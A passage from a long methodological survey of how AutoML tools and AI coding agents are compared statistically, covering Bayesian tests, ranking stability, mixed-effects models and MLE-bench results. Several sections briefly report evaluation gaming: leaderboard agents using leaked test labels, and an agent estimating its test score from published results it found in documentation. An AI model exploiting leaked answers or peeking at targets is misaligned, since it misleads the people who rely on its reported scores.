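The 0.5 represents a weak initial assumption of equality. For example, in AutoMLBench's comparison of auto-sklearn with and without its warm start at 10 minutes, the warm-started version was better on 28 datasets, worse on 12 and roughly level on the other 59. The estimated shares are 28% better, 12% worse and 60% level, and the probability that level results are the most common kind is above 0.999. Eldeeb and colleagues report a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.009 for the same pair. The warm start therefore has a statistically significant effect at 10 minutes, but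 on most datasets a user would hardly notice it.

The Bayesian signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. It gives each dataset a random weight $w_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and considers every pair of datasets. The share of evidence for the second tool is

$$\theta_B = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\, I(z_i + z_j > 2r)$$

where $z_i$ is the second tool's lead on dataset $i$, $r$ is the limit of the equivalence region, and $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the weighted share of pairs whose average difference favours the second tool by more than $r$. The other two shares follow in the same way. The computer draws new weights 150,000 times and records how often each share is the largest.

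Benavoli and colleagues applied this test to five classifiers on 54 datasets. The table compares some of their results with ordinary Wilcoxon p-values. J48 is a decision tree, "grafted" J48 is a slight variation of it, and AODE is another refinement of naive Bayes.

| Pair | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J48, grafted J48 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
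| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The difference between the two versions of J48 is statistically significant, but they are practically equivalent. Two other pairs have large p-values for different reasons. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are probably equivalent, while naive Bayes and J48 almost certainly are not, but there are too few data to tell which is better.

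Benavoli and colleagues also tested each pair on each dataset separately, for a total of 540 comparisons. An ordinary significance test found 199 significant differences. A Bayesian test, with a required probability of 0.95, classified 142 of these as large enough to matter and 6 as practical ties, and was inconclusive for the remaining 51. It also classified 74 of the 341 comparisons without a significant difference as practical ties.

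The experimenter must also choose the width of the equivalence region. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses one percentage point of accuracy but acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. One point is a tiny difference on some datasets, but on sylvine it would make every pair of tools that finished equivalent, because they were all within 0.005 of one another. Log loss and regression errors need different limits. The initial assumption matters less. AODE's probability of beating naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904 whether the analysis started from equality or from an extreme lead for either classifier.

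Researchers have been slow to adopt these tests in place of the older ones. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the average rank as perhaps still the most common way to compare several algorithms. Some researchers use both approaches. For example, *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) pairs critical difference diagrams with the Bayesian signed-rank test.

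### The p-values in AutoMLBench

Eldeeb and colleagues compared every pair of entries in AutoMLBench with the Wilcoxon test, so each p-value depends only on the two entries being compared. With ten configurations and the random forest baseline, there are 55 pairs at each of four time budgets, or 220 tests. They don't mention correcting for multiple tests. If none of the entries differed, about 11 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

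About 150 of the 220 pairwise comparisons have p-values below 0.05, so most of these differences are probably real. Correcting for multiple comparisons would mainly remove the weaker ones. At 240 minutes, 42 of the 55 pairs have p-values below 0.05, and about 27 remain significant after Holm's correction.

Whether two tools differ significantly often depends on the time budget. Of the 55 pairs, 28 differ significantly at all four budgets, 10 at none, and 17 at some but not others. Eight of those 17 include TPOT or Recipe, which completed many more datasets when they had more time. Some of the other changes are trivial. For example, comparing Auto-sklearn without its warm start or ensemble with SmartML without its ensemble gives p-values of 0.042, 0.064, 0.039 and 0.004 at the four budgets. Between 10 and 60 minutes, the difference goes from significant to not significant and back, although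 the evidence stays almost the same.

TPOT and warm-started auto-sklearn without the ensemble show a much larger change. The weighted means in this table count failed runs as zero.

| Budget (minutes) | p-value | Datasets TPOT completed | Plain mean: TPOT | Plain mean: auto-sklearn | Weighted mean: TPOT | Weighted mean: auto-sklearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.330 | 43% | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.383 | 0.855 |
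| 30 | 0.316 | 59% | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.518 | 0.859 |
| 60 | 0.067 | 70% | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 240 | 0.001 | 89% | 0.888 | 0.873 | 0.790 | 0.864 |

Eldeeb and colleagues write that TPOT is significantly better than this version of auto-sklearn at both 60 and 240 minutes. But their table gives a p-value of 0.067 at 60 minutes, which is above their threshold of 0.05. The result at 240 minutes remains significant after Holm's correction.

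The p-value fell from 0.330 at 10 minutes to 0.001 at 240, while TPOT's lead over auto-sklearn in the plain mean shrank from 0.026 to 0.015, though the two means cover different datasets. A larger sample explains part of the drop in the p-value. If the test uses only datasets that both tools completed, it had about 43 at 10 minutes and 89 at 240. A p-value of 0.330 corresponds to a $z$ of 0.97. With the same typical advantage on 89 datasets, $z$ would be $0.97\sqrt{89/43} = 1.40$ and the p-value about 0.16. For the p-value to reach 0.001, TPOT must also have improved relative to auto-sklearn, or done especially well on the datasets that it could finish only with more time.

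Which tool ranks higher also depends on whether failed runs are excluded. At 240 minutes, TPOT is significantly better on the datasets that both tools completed. If failed runs count as zero, auto-sklearn has the higher mean at every time budget, including 240 minutes.

### Unfair comparisons with small p-values

A small p-value is evidence that a tool's lead isn't due to luck, but it can't rule out an unfair protocol, as Orcetra's original lead over FLAML showed.

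Testing on more datasets makes a small unfair advantage more likely to appear statistically significant. Suppose two tools are equally good, but one runs past its time budget and gains 0.002 in accuracy on average. If the difference between them varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected $z$ is $0.2\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of datasets. With 25 datasets, $z$ is 1 and the p-value is 0.32. With 100 datasets the p-value is 0.046, and with 400 it is 0.00006.

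A p-value also can't correct for developers tuning their tools on the benchmark's datasets. Partly for this reason, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues suggest reading a p-value only as a description of how consistently one method beat another on those datasets, not as evidence that the lead would hold on new data.

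## How to measure whether a ranking depends on the settings

Suppose tool A beats tool B with a p-value of 0.20 at 10 minutes and 0.005 at 60 minutes. These p-values are not enough to conclude that the time budget matters, because each compares A with B at only one budget.

### Why two p-values don't test a change

Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, works through these same two p-values, which correspond to $z$ values of 1.28 and 2.81. If they come from independent experiments, the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$, so

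$$\frac{2.81 - 1.28}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.08$$

This has a p-value of about 0.28. Two runs of an identical experiment could easily differ that much.

The mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated the mismatched p-values as a sex difference. Only 48 articles reported a direct test that supported the title, and 18 reported a test that contradicted it.

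Separate significance tests can also miss a change in the gap between two groups. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example in which the groups' scores don't differ significantly on an immediate test (p = 0.908) or a delayed one (p = 0.174), although a plot suggests that the gap changed.

### Testing the change in the gap

If the gap between two tools depends on a setting, statisticians call this an interaction between tool and setting. More time may raise both tools' scores by two points, in which case the budget matters but there is no interaction. To test for one, the experimenter calculates A's lead over B on every dataset at both budgets, subtracts one lead from the other, and tests the changes. Here is a made-up example in percentage points of F1:

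| Dataset | A's lead, 10 minutes | A's lead, 60 minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +1.1 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | +3.0 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 5 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| 6 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 7 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 8 | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | +1.33 | +0.99 | −0.34 |
| Wilcoxon p-value | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.313 |

A's lead is significant at 10 minutes but not at 60, yet the change in the lead is far from significant.

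Using the same datasets at both budgets makes this test more sensitive, because a dataset that suits A at 10 minutes usually suits it at 60 too. If A's leads at the two budgets have a correlation of 0.8 and vary equally, the $\sqrt{2}$ in Gelman's calculation becomes $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} = 0.63$, which gives a result of 2.42 and a p-value of 0.016. The same pair of p-values can therefore occur whether or not there is a clear change in A's lead, so readers need the scores on each dataset to tell.

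Eldeeb and colleagues tested pairs of tools at one budget and pairs of budgets for one tool, but neither kind of test measures whether the gap between two tools changes with the budget. A direct test needs four scores per dataset, one for each of the two tools at each of the two budgets. If the test included TPOT at 10 minutes, TPOT's failures would rule out more than half of AutoMLBench's datasets. Filling in the missing scores would keep those datasets, but the test would then partly measure how often the tools fail.

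An interaction reverses the ranking only if it goes against the original leader and is larger than the original lead, as Kendiukhov (2026) points out in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*. In the table, A loses 0.34 points of its 1.33-point lead, so it stays ahead.

### Counting the pairs that change order

With many tools, Kendall's tau summarises how far two rankings agree:

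$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and 0 when the two rankings order half the pairs differently. The ten entries that Campero Jurado and colleagues ranked make 45 pairs. Three pairs change order between the 5-minute and 60-minute rankings and 42 do not, so tau is $(42-3)/45 = 0.87$.

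The ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ten mean ranks is higher, at 0.95, because the top two and bottom two entries account for 93% of it. If the middle six finished in reverse order at 5 minutes, the Pearson correlation would still be 0.81, but tau would fall to 0.29.

Tau counts every swap equally. A change of leader lowers tau no more than a swap between the seventh and eighth tools, and a swap between nearly tied tools lowers it as much as a swap between tools with very different scores. It helps to report separately how often the leader stays first.

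Kendiukhov compared six methods for inferring which genes regulate others, and counted how often two methods swapped order when a setting changed. Changing the list of candidate gene pairs reversed 16.3% of the comparisons between two methods, changing the tissue reversed 19.3%, and changing the reference database reversed 32.1%. Changing how the software matched gene names reversed none of 165 comparisons. If no methods tie, a reversal rate of 32.1% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.36.

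When Kendiukhov shuffled the scores between methods, the average reversal rate when the candidate list changed was 50%, far above the observed 16.3%. This shows only that the rankings from different candidate lists have something in common. Two equally good methods can also swap places when a researcher repeats the experiment with the same settings, and Kendiukhov had too few repeated results to subtract those swaps from the observed rate.

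*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables containing text, makes a better comparison. It ranks the pipelines separately in each field, such as food or education, and checks the result against 200 random subsets with the same number of tables. Agreement with the full ranking was 0.27 for the six food tables, lower than random sets of six would usually give. All the other fields were within the random range, though education was borderline. Text length mattered much more than field. Tau was about 0.09 between the ranking on the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the ranking on the third with the most, so roughly 45% of pipeline pairs changed order.

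### Resampling the datasets

A bootstrap imitates running the benchmark on another sample of similar datasets. For a benchmark of 50 datasets, a computer draws 50 from the list with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the ranking from the existing results, without running the tools again, then repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each tool comes first.

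In the eight-dataset example, under a normal approximation to the bootstrap, A leads at 60 minutes in about 97% of samples, and its lead shrinks between the budgets in about 88%. The 95% interval for the change in A's lead runs from −0.9 to +0.2 points, so A could be losing most of its lead. The p-value of 0.313 is therefore poor evidence that the budget makes no difference. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because there are only eight datasets.

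When a ranking is recomputed on resampled data, the middle places often change. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) compares eight language models that infer the structure of prompts, and scores all of them on the same resampled prompts. The last model kept its place in 99% of the samples. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, though one of them had results for only three prompts. The middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48%.

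The interval around a mean rank also depends on whether splits or whole datasets are resampled. *TabPFN-3* resamples individual splits of datasets, while *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* resamples whole datasets and keeps all their runs together. The second method is safer because splits of one dataset, like AMLB's folds, aren't independent. With ten splits per dataset and a correlation of 0.8 between their results, treating the splits as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.8}$, or about 2.9.

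Separate intervals for two models' ratings can overlap even if one model is reliably better, because the same datasets may raise or lower both ratings. *TILE* (2026), which introduces a model for tables with text, therefore calculates the gap between two models in each resample. The new model's lead over one rival has a 95% interval of 284 to 408 Elo points and is positive in all 200 samples. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) relies on overlapping intervals when it describes the top of TabArena's leaderboard as a statistical tie. That is surely right for Mitra-v2's 1-point lead over TabFM, but less certain for its 25-point lead over EXAONE-Tabular.

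The Mitra-v2 report also notes that TabArena's intervals don't account for implementation choices. More generally, a bootstrap can't reveal the effect of anything the benchmark held constant. If every tool ran for an hour, resampling the results can't show how the tools would rank at 10 minutes.

Comparing rankings from non-overlapping sets of datasets is a stricter test of stability than comparing a subset with the full set. Two random halves of STRABLE, with 54 tables each, gave rankings with an average tau of 0.86, so they ordered about 7% of pairs differently. STRABLE estimates that the full benchmark's ranking would have a tau of 0.93 with the ranking over all tables of this kind. By contrast, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) compares subsets of its 899 test questions with the full set. The leading language model stayed first in 94% of subsets with half the questions and in all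 subsets with 90% of them, but the second result is weak evidence of stability because those subsets are nearly the same as the full set.

STRABLE's mathematical model also explains why close tools swap. If two tools differ by $\Delta$ in true average score, and each one's score varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then $N$ datasets put them in the right order with probability

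$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 108 datasets, a true difference of 0.02 gives the right order 99.8% of the time, but a difference of 0.005 does so only 77% of the time. Reaching 95% for the smaller difference would take about 540 datasets.

### Separating seeds, splits and datasets

A tool's score on a dataset also varies with the random seed, which fixes the tool's chance decisions, and with the split into training and test data. Suppose A's true lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated runs on one dataset vary by another 3. With $N$ datasets and $R$ independent runs on each, the standard error of the average lead is

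$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{N} + \frac{3^2}{NR}}$$

Ten runs on each of 50 datasets give a standard error of 0.31 points, while five runs on each of 100 datasets, the same total, give 0.24. More runs per dataset shrink only the second term, so even unlimited runs on the 50 datasets would leave a standard error of 0.28.

To separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the split, an experimenter has to run several seeds on each split. If every run changes both, their effects are mixed together.

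*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each of 44 models on each of TabArena's 51 datasets. CatBoost's ranges are wide on most datasets, so its exact rank there is uncertain. RealMLP's ranges are narrow on some datasets and wide on others. An interval around a single overall rating would not show this difference.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates these sources of variation together. For a benchmark with several tools, budgets and datasets, a suitable model is

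$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{tool}} + \beta_{\text{budget}} + \gamma_{\text{tool,budget}} + b_{\text{dataset}} + u_{\text{tool,dataset}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a score, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\varepsilon$ is leftover noise. The fixed effects $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the particular tools and budgets in the study, with $\gamma$ as the interaction between tool and budget. The random effects $b$ and $u$ treat the datasets as a sample from a larger population, where $b$ is how hard a dataset is for every tool and $u$ is how well it suits a particular one.

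Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024) used linear mixed-effects models to compare hyperparameter optimisers in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*. To test whether a term belongs in the model, they fit the data with and without it. If the term has no effect, twice the gain in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. In one simulated dataset, adding the budget raised the log-likelihood from −4730.37 to −4316.33, a test statistic of 828. Adding an interaction between algorithm and budget raised the statistic by only 0.007 (p = 0.996), so the budget changed the scores but not the gaps between the algorithms.

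They also reanalysed real results for three optimisers on more than 30 benchmark problems, with 50 seeds each. They concluded that the model should include an interaction with budget and that the seed had no significant effect. One of the optimisers, PriorBand, starts from an expert's guess at good settings, and its developers had tested it with both good guesses and deliberately bad ones. On two problems the model showed no significant difference between the two, which an overall average would have hidden. Many of the "bad" guesses on those problems turned out to be quite good.

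Some of the formulas in this analysis leave out $u$, so they allow a problem to be harder for every algorithm but not to favour one of them. If a problem suits PriorBand, 50 seeds on it can then look like 50 independent pieces of evidence. Geburek and colleagues warn that the models are slow to fit and easy to misuse, and that a complex model can show differences that don't exist. They recommend using simple formulas and consulting a statistician about anything more complex.

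Other researchers have used similar models. *DECoVaC* (2019) separates variation due to seeds from variation due to hyperparameters. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) uses mixed-effects tests to check its main results. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) groups its evaluation runs by the seed of the search that produced them. However, it drops results more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction. About 5% of ordinary results fall outside that limit, so removing them makes the noise look smaller than it is.

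Pooling results from different settings without an interaction term can hide a change in how methods compare. In *Algebraic Machine Learning for Small-to-Medium Datasets Is Competitive against Strong Standard Baselines*, Méndez, Martin-Maroto and de Polavieja (2026) pooled results from 12 image datasets at up to six training sizes, and their method significantly beat every rival. But the paper also reports each size separately, and at the largest, 2,000 images, convolutional neural networks had become competitive with the method.

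### Repeating the analysis under many reasonable choices

Researchers can also analyse one benchmark in every defensible way and count how often the winner changes. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) did this in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* for 13 methods of predicting how long cancer patients survive. They combined nine choices of datasets (all 18, or one of eight subgroups), two metrics, four ways of filling in results for failed runs and four ways of averaging, which gave $9 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 288$ rankings.

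Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second place. Even the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which ignores all differences between patients, reached third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once.

A researcher could produce a flattering result without trying all 288 combinations of settings. Nießl and colleagues started from the original study's settings and changed one choice at a time, keeping whichever option most helped a chosen method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes.

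The metric and the datasets had the largest effects, while the treatment of failed runs usually had the smallest. This may not hold for AutoML tools, since the treatment of TPOT's failed runs determined whether it ranked above or below Auto-WEKA at 10 minutes. The 288 rankings probably exaggerate the effect of choosing a different kind of dataset, because each subgroup had only eight to ten datasets and some of the variation is sampling noise. In a further 774 rankings based on random subsets of the datasets, the order of the methods varied more when the subsets were smaller. Nießl and colleagues add that many of the methods performed almost equally well, so a tiny difference in performance could change a method's rank.

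A larger study found the same instability among good methods but not among weak ones. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for flagging unusual rows in a table, using 690 datasets and 1,016 combinations of settings. Five of the methods each came first in more than 10% of the combinations. The sixth came first once, and the seventh never did.

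Klüttermann and colleagues then varied one factor at a time and measured how much each program's mean rank changed. A typical standard deviation was 0.34 ranks, which is large when only 1.51 ranks separate the best program from the worst. The choice of datasets and hyperparameters had the most influence, the metric had less, and seeds had very little. They recommend using at least 200 datasets, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2. They drew hyperparameters at random, so some of the instability may come from settings that a careful user would reject. However, they expect neural networks to be even more sensitive.

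These counts treat every combination as equally reasonable, which few researchers would accept for their own data. They also cover only the choices that someone thought to vary. Nießl and colleagues could produce 288 rankings without training any new models because they already had the scores. Adding the time budget to such an analysis takes far more computation, because every tool has to run again at each budget.

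## Comparisons of AI agents that build models

AI agents can do the job of an AutoML tool by writing their own code. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes such an agent as a language model with tools for inspecting data, editing code, running experiments and reading the validation results. Given a table of bank customers, the agent might look at the columns, write a script that trains gradient-boosted trees, check the validation score, add a column for the debt-to-income ratio, and run the script again. When it runs out of time or has no more changes to try, it submits predictions for the test rows.

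*1GC-7RC* (2026) points out that AutoGluon and FLAML search a predefined space, whereas a coding agent reads and writes files and runs commands. An experimenter therefore can't list everything the agent may try. The agent's search space depends on its instructions, the installed libraries and the scaffold, which is the program that connects the language model to its tools. The number of attempts is another setting that can affect the comparison, because the same agent may write quite different code each time.

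The budget can be set in hours, dollars or tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Agents with the same time limit can use different numbers of tokens. Fu and colleagues gave five agents the same limit of six hours or 96 trials per dataset, and over 51 datasets the agents read between 1.3 and 12.1 billion tokens.

### Attempts, hours and scaffolds in MLE-bench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, covering images, text and sound as well as tables. An attempt earns a medal if its score would have won one on the competition's original leaderboard. Each agent had 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one graphics processor. With a scaffold called AIDE, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts and its GPT-4o in 8.7%. Those models are long out of date, but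 *MLE-bench* also varied the settings for GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o's setting | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| Standard (AIDE, 24 hours, one graphics processor) | 8.7% |
| 100 hours | 11.8% |
| No graphics processor | 9.1% |
| Two graphics processors | 10.2% |
| OpenHands scaffold | 4.4% |
| MLAB scaffold | 0.8% |
| Best of six attempts | 17.0% |

Changing the hardware made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second graphics processor. Changing the scaffold mattered far more, partly because the scaffolds ran for different lengths of time. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements. Most settings had three runs per competition, but the standard one had 36.

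GPT-4o with six attempts at each competition matches the medal rate of o1-preview with one. They tie only because GPT-4o gets more attempts, since o1-preview's rate also roughly doubles with six. The best-of-six figure counts a competition as won if any attempt earns a medal, so it uses test-set results to choose among the attempts. A user with six sets of predictions wouldn't have those results and so wouldn't know which set to submit.

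Giving both agents more attempts could reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A always wins a medal on the same 25% of competitions, while agent B has a 20% chance of a medal on each attempt at any competition. A leads with one attempt, but with six, B wins at least one medal on $1 - 0.8^6 = 74\%$ of competitions, while A stays at 25%. Real agents fall between these extremes. If o1-preview had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal on every attempt, it would have won at least one on 77% of competitions after eight attempts, but its actual figure was 34.1%.

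Better scaffolds have continued to raise scores. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* varied how agents search through candidate solutions and the kinds of edits they make. The best combination raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 easier competitions, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

### Newer results by running time and difficulty

The public leaderboard on the *mle bench* page has entries up to February 2026. Disarray and LoongFlow have the highest medal rates, at 77.8% and 62.7%, but the developers of both disclosed that their agents use leaked test labels. The page lists four competitions whose files reveal answers. LoongFlow's lead over the next agent, MLEvolve, is three medals in 225 runs, so medals in all three runs of one of these competitions could account for it.

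MLEvolve and PiEvolve share the highest rate among entries without disclosed leakage, 61.3%, but MLEvolve ran for 12 hours and PiEvolve for 24. PiEvolve's 12-hour entry reached 52.0%, so MLEvolve leads by 9 points at equal time. Both agents use the same main language model. PiEvolve's 24-hour entry beats the 24-hour entries of Famou-Agent 2.0 (59.6%) and ML-Master 2.0 (56.4%), but its 12-hour entry trails both.

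Task difficulty can also reverse the ranking of agents. MLE-bench rates a competition "low" in complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time, and "high" if it would take more than ten hours.

| Competitions | R&D-Agent with GPT-5, 12 hours | Famou-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low (22) | 68.2% | 62.1% |
| Medium (38) | 21.1% | 36.8% |
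| High (15) | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| All (75) | 35.1% | 43.6% |

Famou-Agent scores higher on the full benchmark, but R&D-Agent scores higher on the low-complexity competitions. These make up the Lite version, which the page offers to people who lack the resources to run the full benchmark. R&D-Agent would lead overall if more than about 70% of the competitions were low in complexity. Its lead on that group is only four medals in 66 runs, which could be due to chance. Famou-Agent leads by 23 medals in 159 runs on the other competitions, where its extra 12 hours may have helped most.

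Agents' performance also depends on the subject of the tasks. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia et al. (2026) tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent on medical-imaging challenges, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. This shows a steep drop in performance, but not whether the agents changed order.

Cost limits how well anyone can check such results. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) used ten seeds on nine tabular tasks, which took more than a thousand runs of two hours each on 22 processor cores. The study used GPT-5-mini, a small model, because repeating it with a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

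### Shorter budgets and changed instructions

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) compared ten language models in the same scaffold on four tabular competitions, with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. On a competition about bank customers, MiniMax-M2.1 had the best median AUC at 4 minutes (0.9267) and GPT OSS 120B had the best at 20 minutes (0.9280). This change can't be attributed to the time limit alone, because the 20-minute instructions also told agents to focus on XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. Each median also comes from only five runs.

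Those five are the earliest successful runs, so failures don't lower a model's score. In 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition, the median never got worse as time increased. If time made no difference and the three medians came in random order, that would happen in only about 7 of 40. So extra time, with the new instructions, generally helped.

Pinchuk's main ranking rescales scores within each competition and time limit so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then keeps each model's best result across the three limits. MiniMax ranks first in three of the four competitions and ties for first with GPT OSS in the bank competition, where GPT OSS also gets a 1 for its 20-minute result.

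*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent using a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could match neural networks from published scientific papers. On the paper's scale, a trivial predictor scores 0 and the published network scores 1. The agent worked without a graphics processor.

| Budget on nine tasks | Runs per task | Mean score |
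|---|---|---|
| One attempt, script limited to 30 minutes | 5 | 0.88 |
| One attempt, script limited to 150 minutes | 3 | 0.88 |
| Best of five attempts by validation score | 1 selection | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 3 | 0.92 |
| Five hours of revision | 2 | 0.96 |

None of the gains over a single 30-minute attempt is statistically significant after Holm's correction (the smallest p-value is 0.16). The agents in the 150-minute and multi-round runs could also read documentation that usually stated the published score. In two five-hour runs, the agent used such scores to estimate its own test result. The extra time may therefore have contributed less to the gains than the table suggests.

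In the main experiment, 23 of 180 attempts across 36 tasks produced no usable predictions. The mean score was 0.857 excluding those attempts and 0.796 counting them as zeros. The median was 0.955 either way.

### Agents against classical search

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) varied an agent's search space directly. The task was to improve the training of a small language model. Each method got three runs and 24 hours of training on one H200 graphics processor, in five-minute trials. The classical methods and one version of the agent tuned the same 14 hyperparameters, while another version of the agent could rewrite the training code.

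| Method | Search space | Mean error (bits per byte, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TPE, a Bayesian method | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |

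The Qwen agent loses to random search when it can only set hyperparameters but beats it when it can edit code, though this reversal rests on three runs per method. Code editing also narrows the agent's gap to TPE but does not close it. Opus 4.6 closes almost all of the remaining gap, trailing TPE by 0.0002, which is much less than the variation between runs.

Ranking the classical methods by their best run instead of their mean would change their order. CMA-ES had the best single run among them, 0.9741, but a worse mean than TPE. The 24-hour limit also excludes the time the language model spends producing suggestions, so a limit on total time would favour the classical methods.

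The best results came from Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes settings and a language model may override it on 30% of trials. With Opus 4.6, Centaur averaged 0.9739.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler arrangement in which a language model suggests hyperparameters but writes no code. The program tried a fixed default pipeline before consulting the language model. On eight tabular datasets with five seeds each, that default alone had a cross-validation accuracy of 88.7%, against 83.7% for random search. When random search started from the same default, the language model led by 0.20 percentage points after two trials, was slightly behind after five, and trailed by 0.37 points after 12.

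The order therefore reverses as the number of trials increases, but the evidence for the later deficit is weak. Its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.82 points, and the calculation treats the five seeds on each dataset as independent. On test data, the language model's final choice was no better than the default. TPE led by 1.18 points on test data, but it had 40 trials to the language model's 12, and the lead shrinks to 0.20 points without one dataset, vehicle.

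### Agents against AutoGluon

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a conventional tool. They gave a coding agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash six hours per dataset to train and combine any models except the foundation model TabFM. A second agent with the same language model, scaffold and time limit could change only the data preparation around TabFM.

| Entry on TabArena's 51 datasets | Time limit | Elo rating |
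|---|---|---|
| Agent with a free choice of other models | 6 hours | 1469 |
| AutoGluon 1.3 | 4 hours | 1490 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | 4 hours | 1668 |
| TabFM without an agent | no search | 1785 |
| Agent preparing data for TabFM | 6 hours | 1980 |

The free agent trails AutoGluon 1.3 by just 21 points, which means an expected win rate of 47%. Against AutoGluon 1.5 its expected win rate is about 24%, so the comparison depends heavily on the tool's version. With access to TabFM, the agent is far ahead of both versions, but TabFM also beats them without an agent.

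The agent's contribution is less certain because the overlap between search and test data mentioned earlier affects all but one of the splits. On the one clean split, the agent with TabFM is rated 1792 and TabFM alone 1790, a gain of 2 points compared with 195 across all splits. All five agents that Fu and colleagues tried beat TabFM+, a version with generic data preparation, across all splits, but three of them fall behind it on the clean split. The best agent, which used Opus 5, has a gain of about 160 points on the clean split, down from 228. The ratings from this single split are noisy, with 95% intervals of more than 150 points either side.

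The comparison doesn't equalise cost either. Those five agents' searches cost about $17,600 in language-model fees, or $69 per agent per dataset, and AutoGluon's users don't pay such fees.

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using an agent on the same four datasets. In the first, the agent revised a neural network directly for 50 trials on each dataset. This cost $20 to $50 per dataset and finished 0.1% behind classical tuning. In the second, the agent wrote alternative versions of the network's parts, such as its data preparation and training procedure, and a classical search chose among them. This cost about $10 once, for use on any number of datasets, and finished 1.3% ahead of classical tuning.

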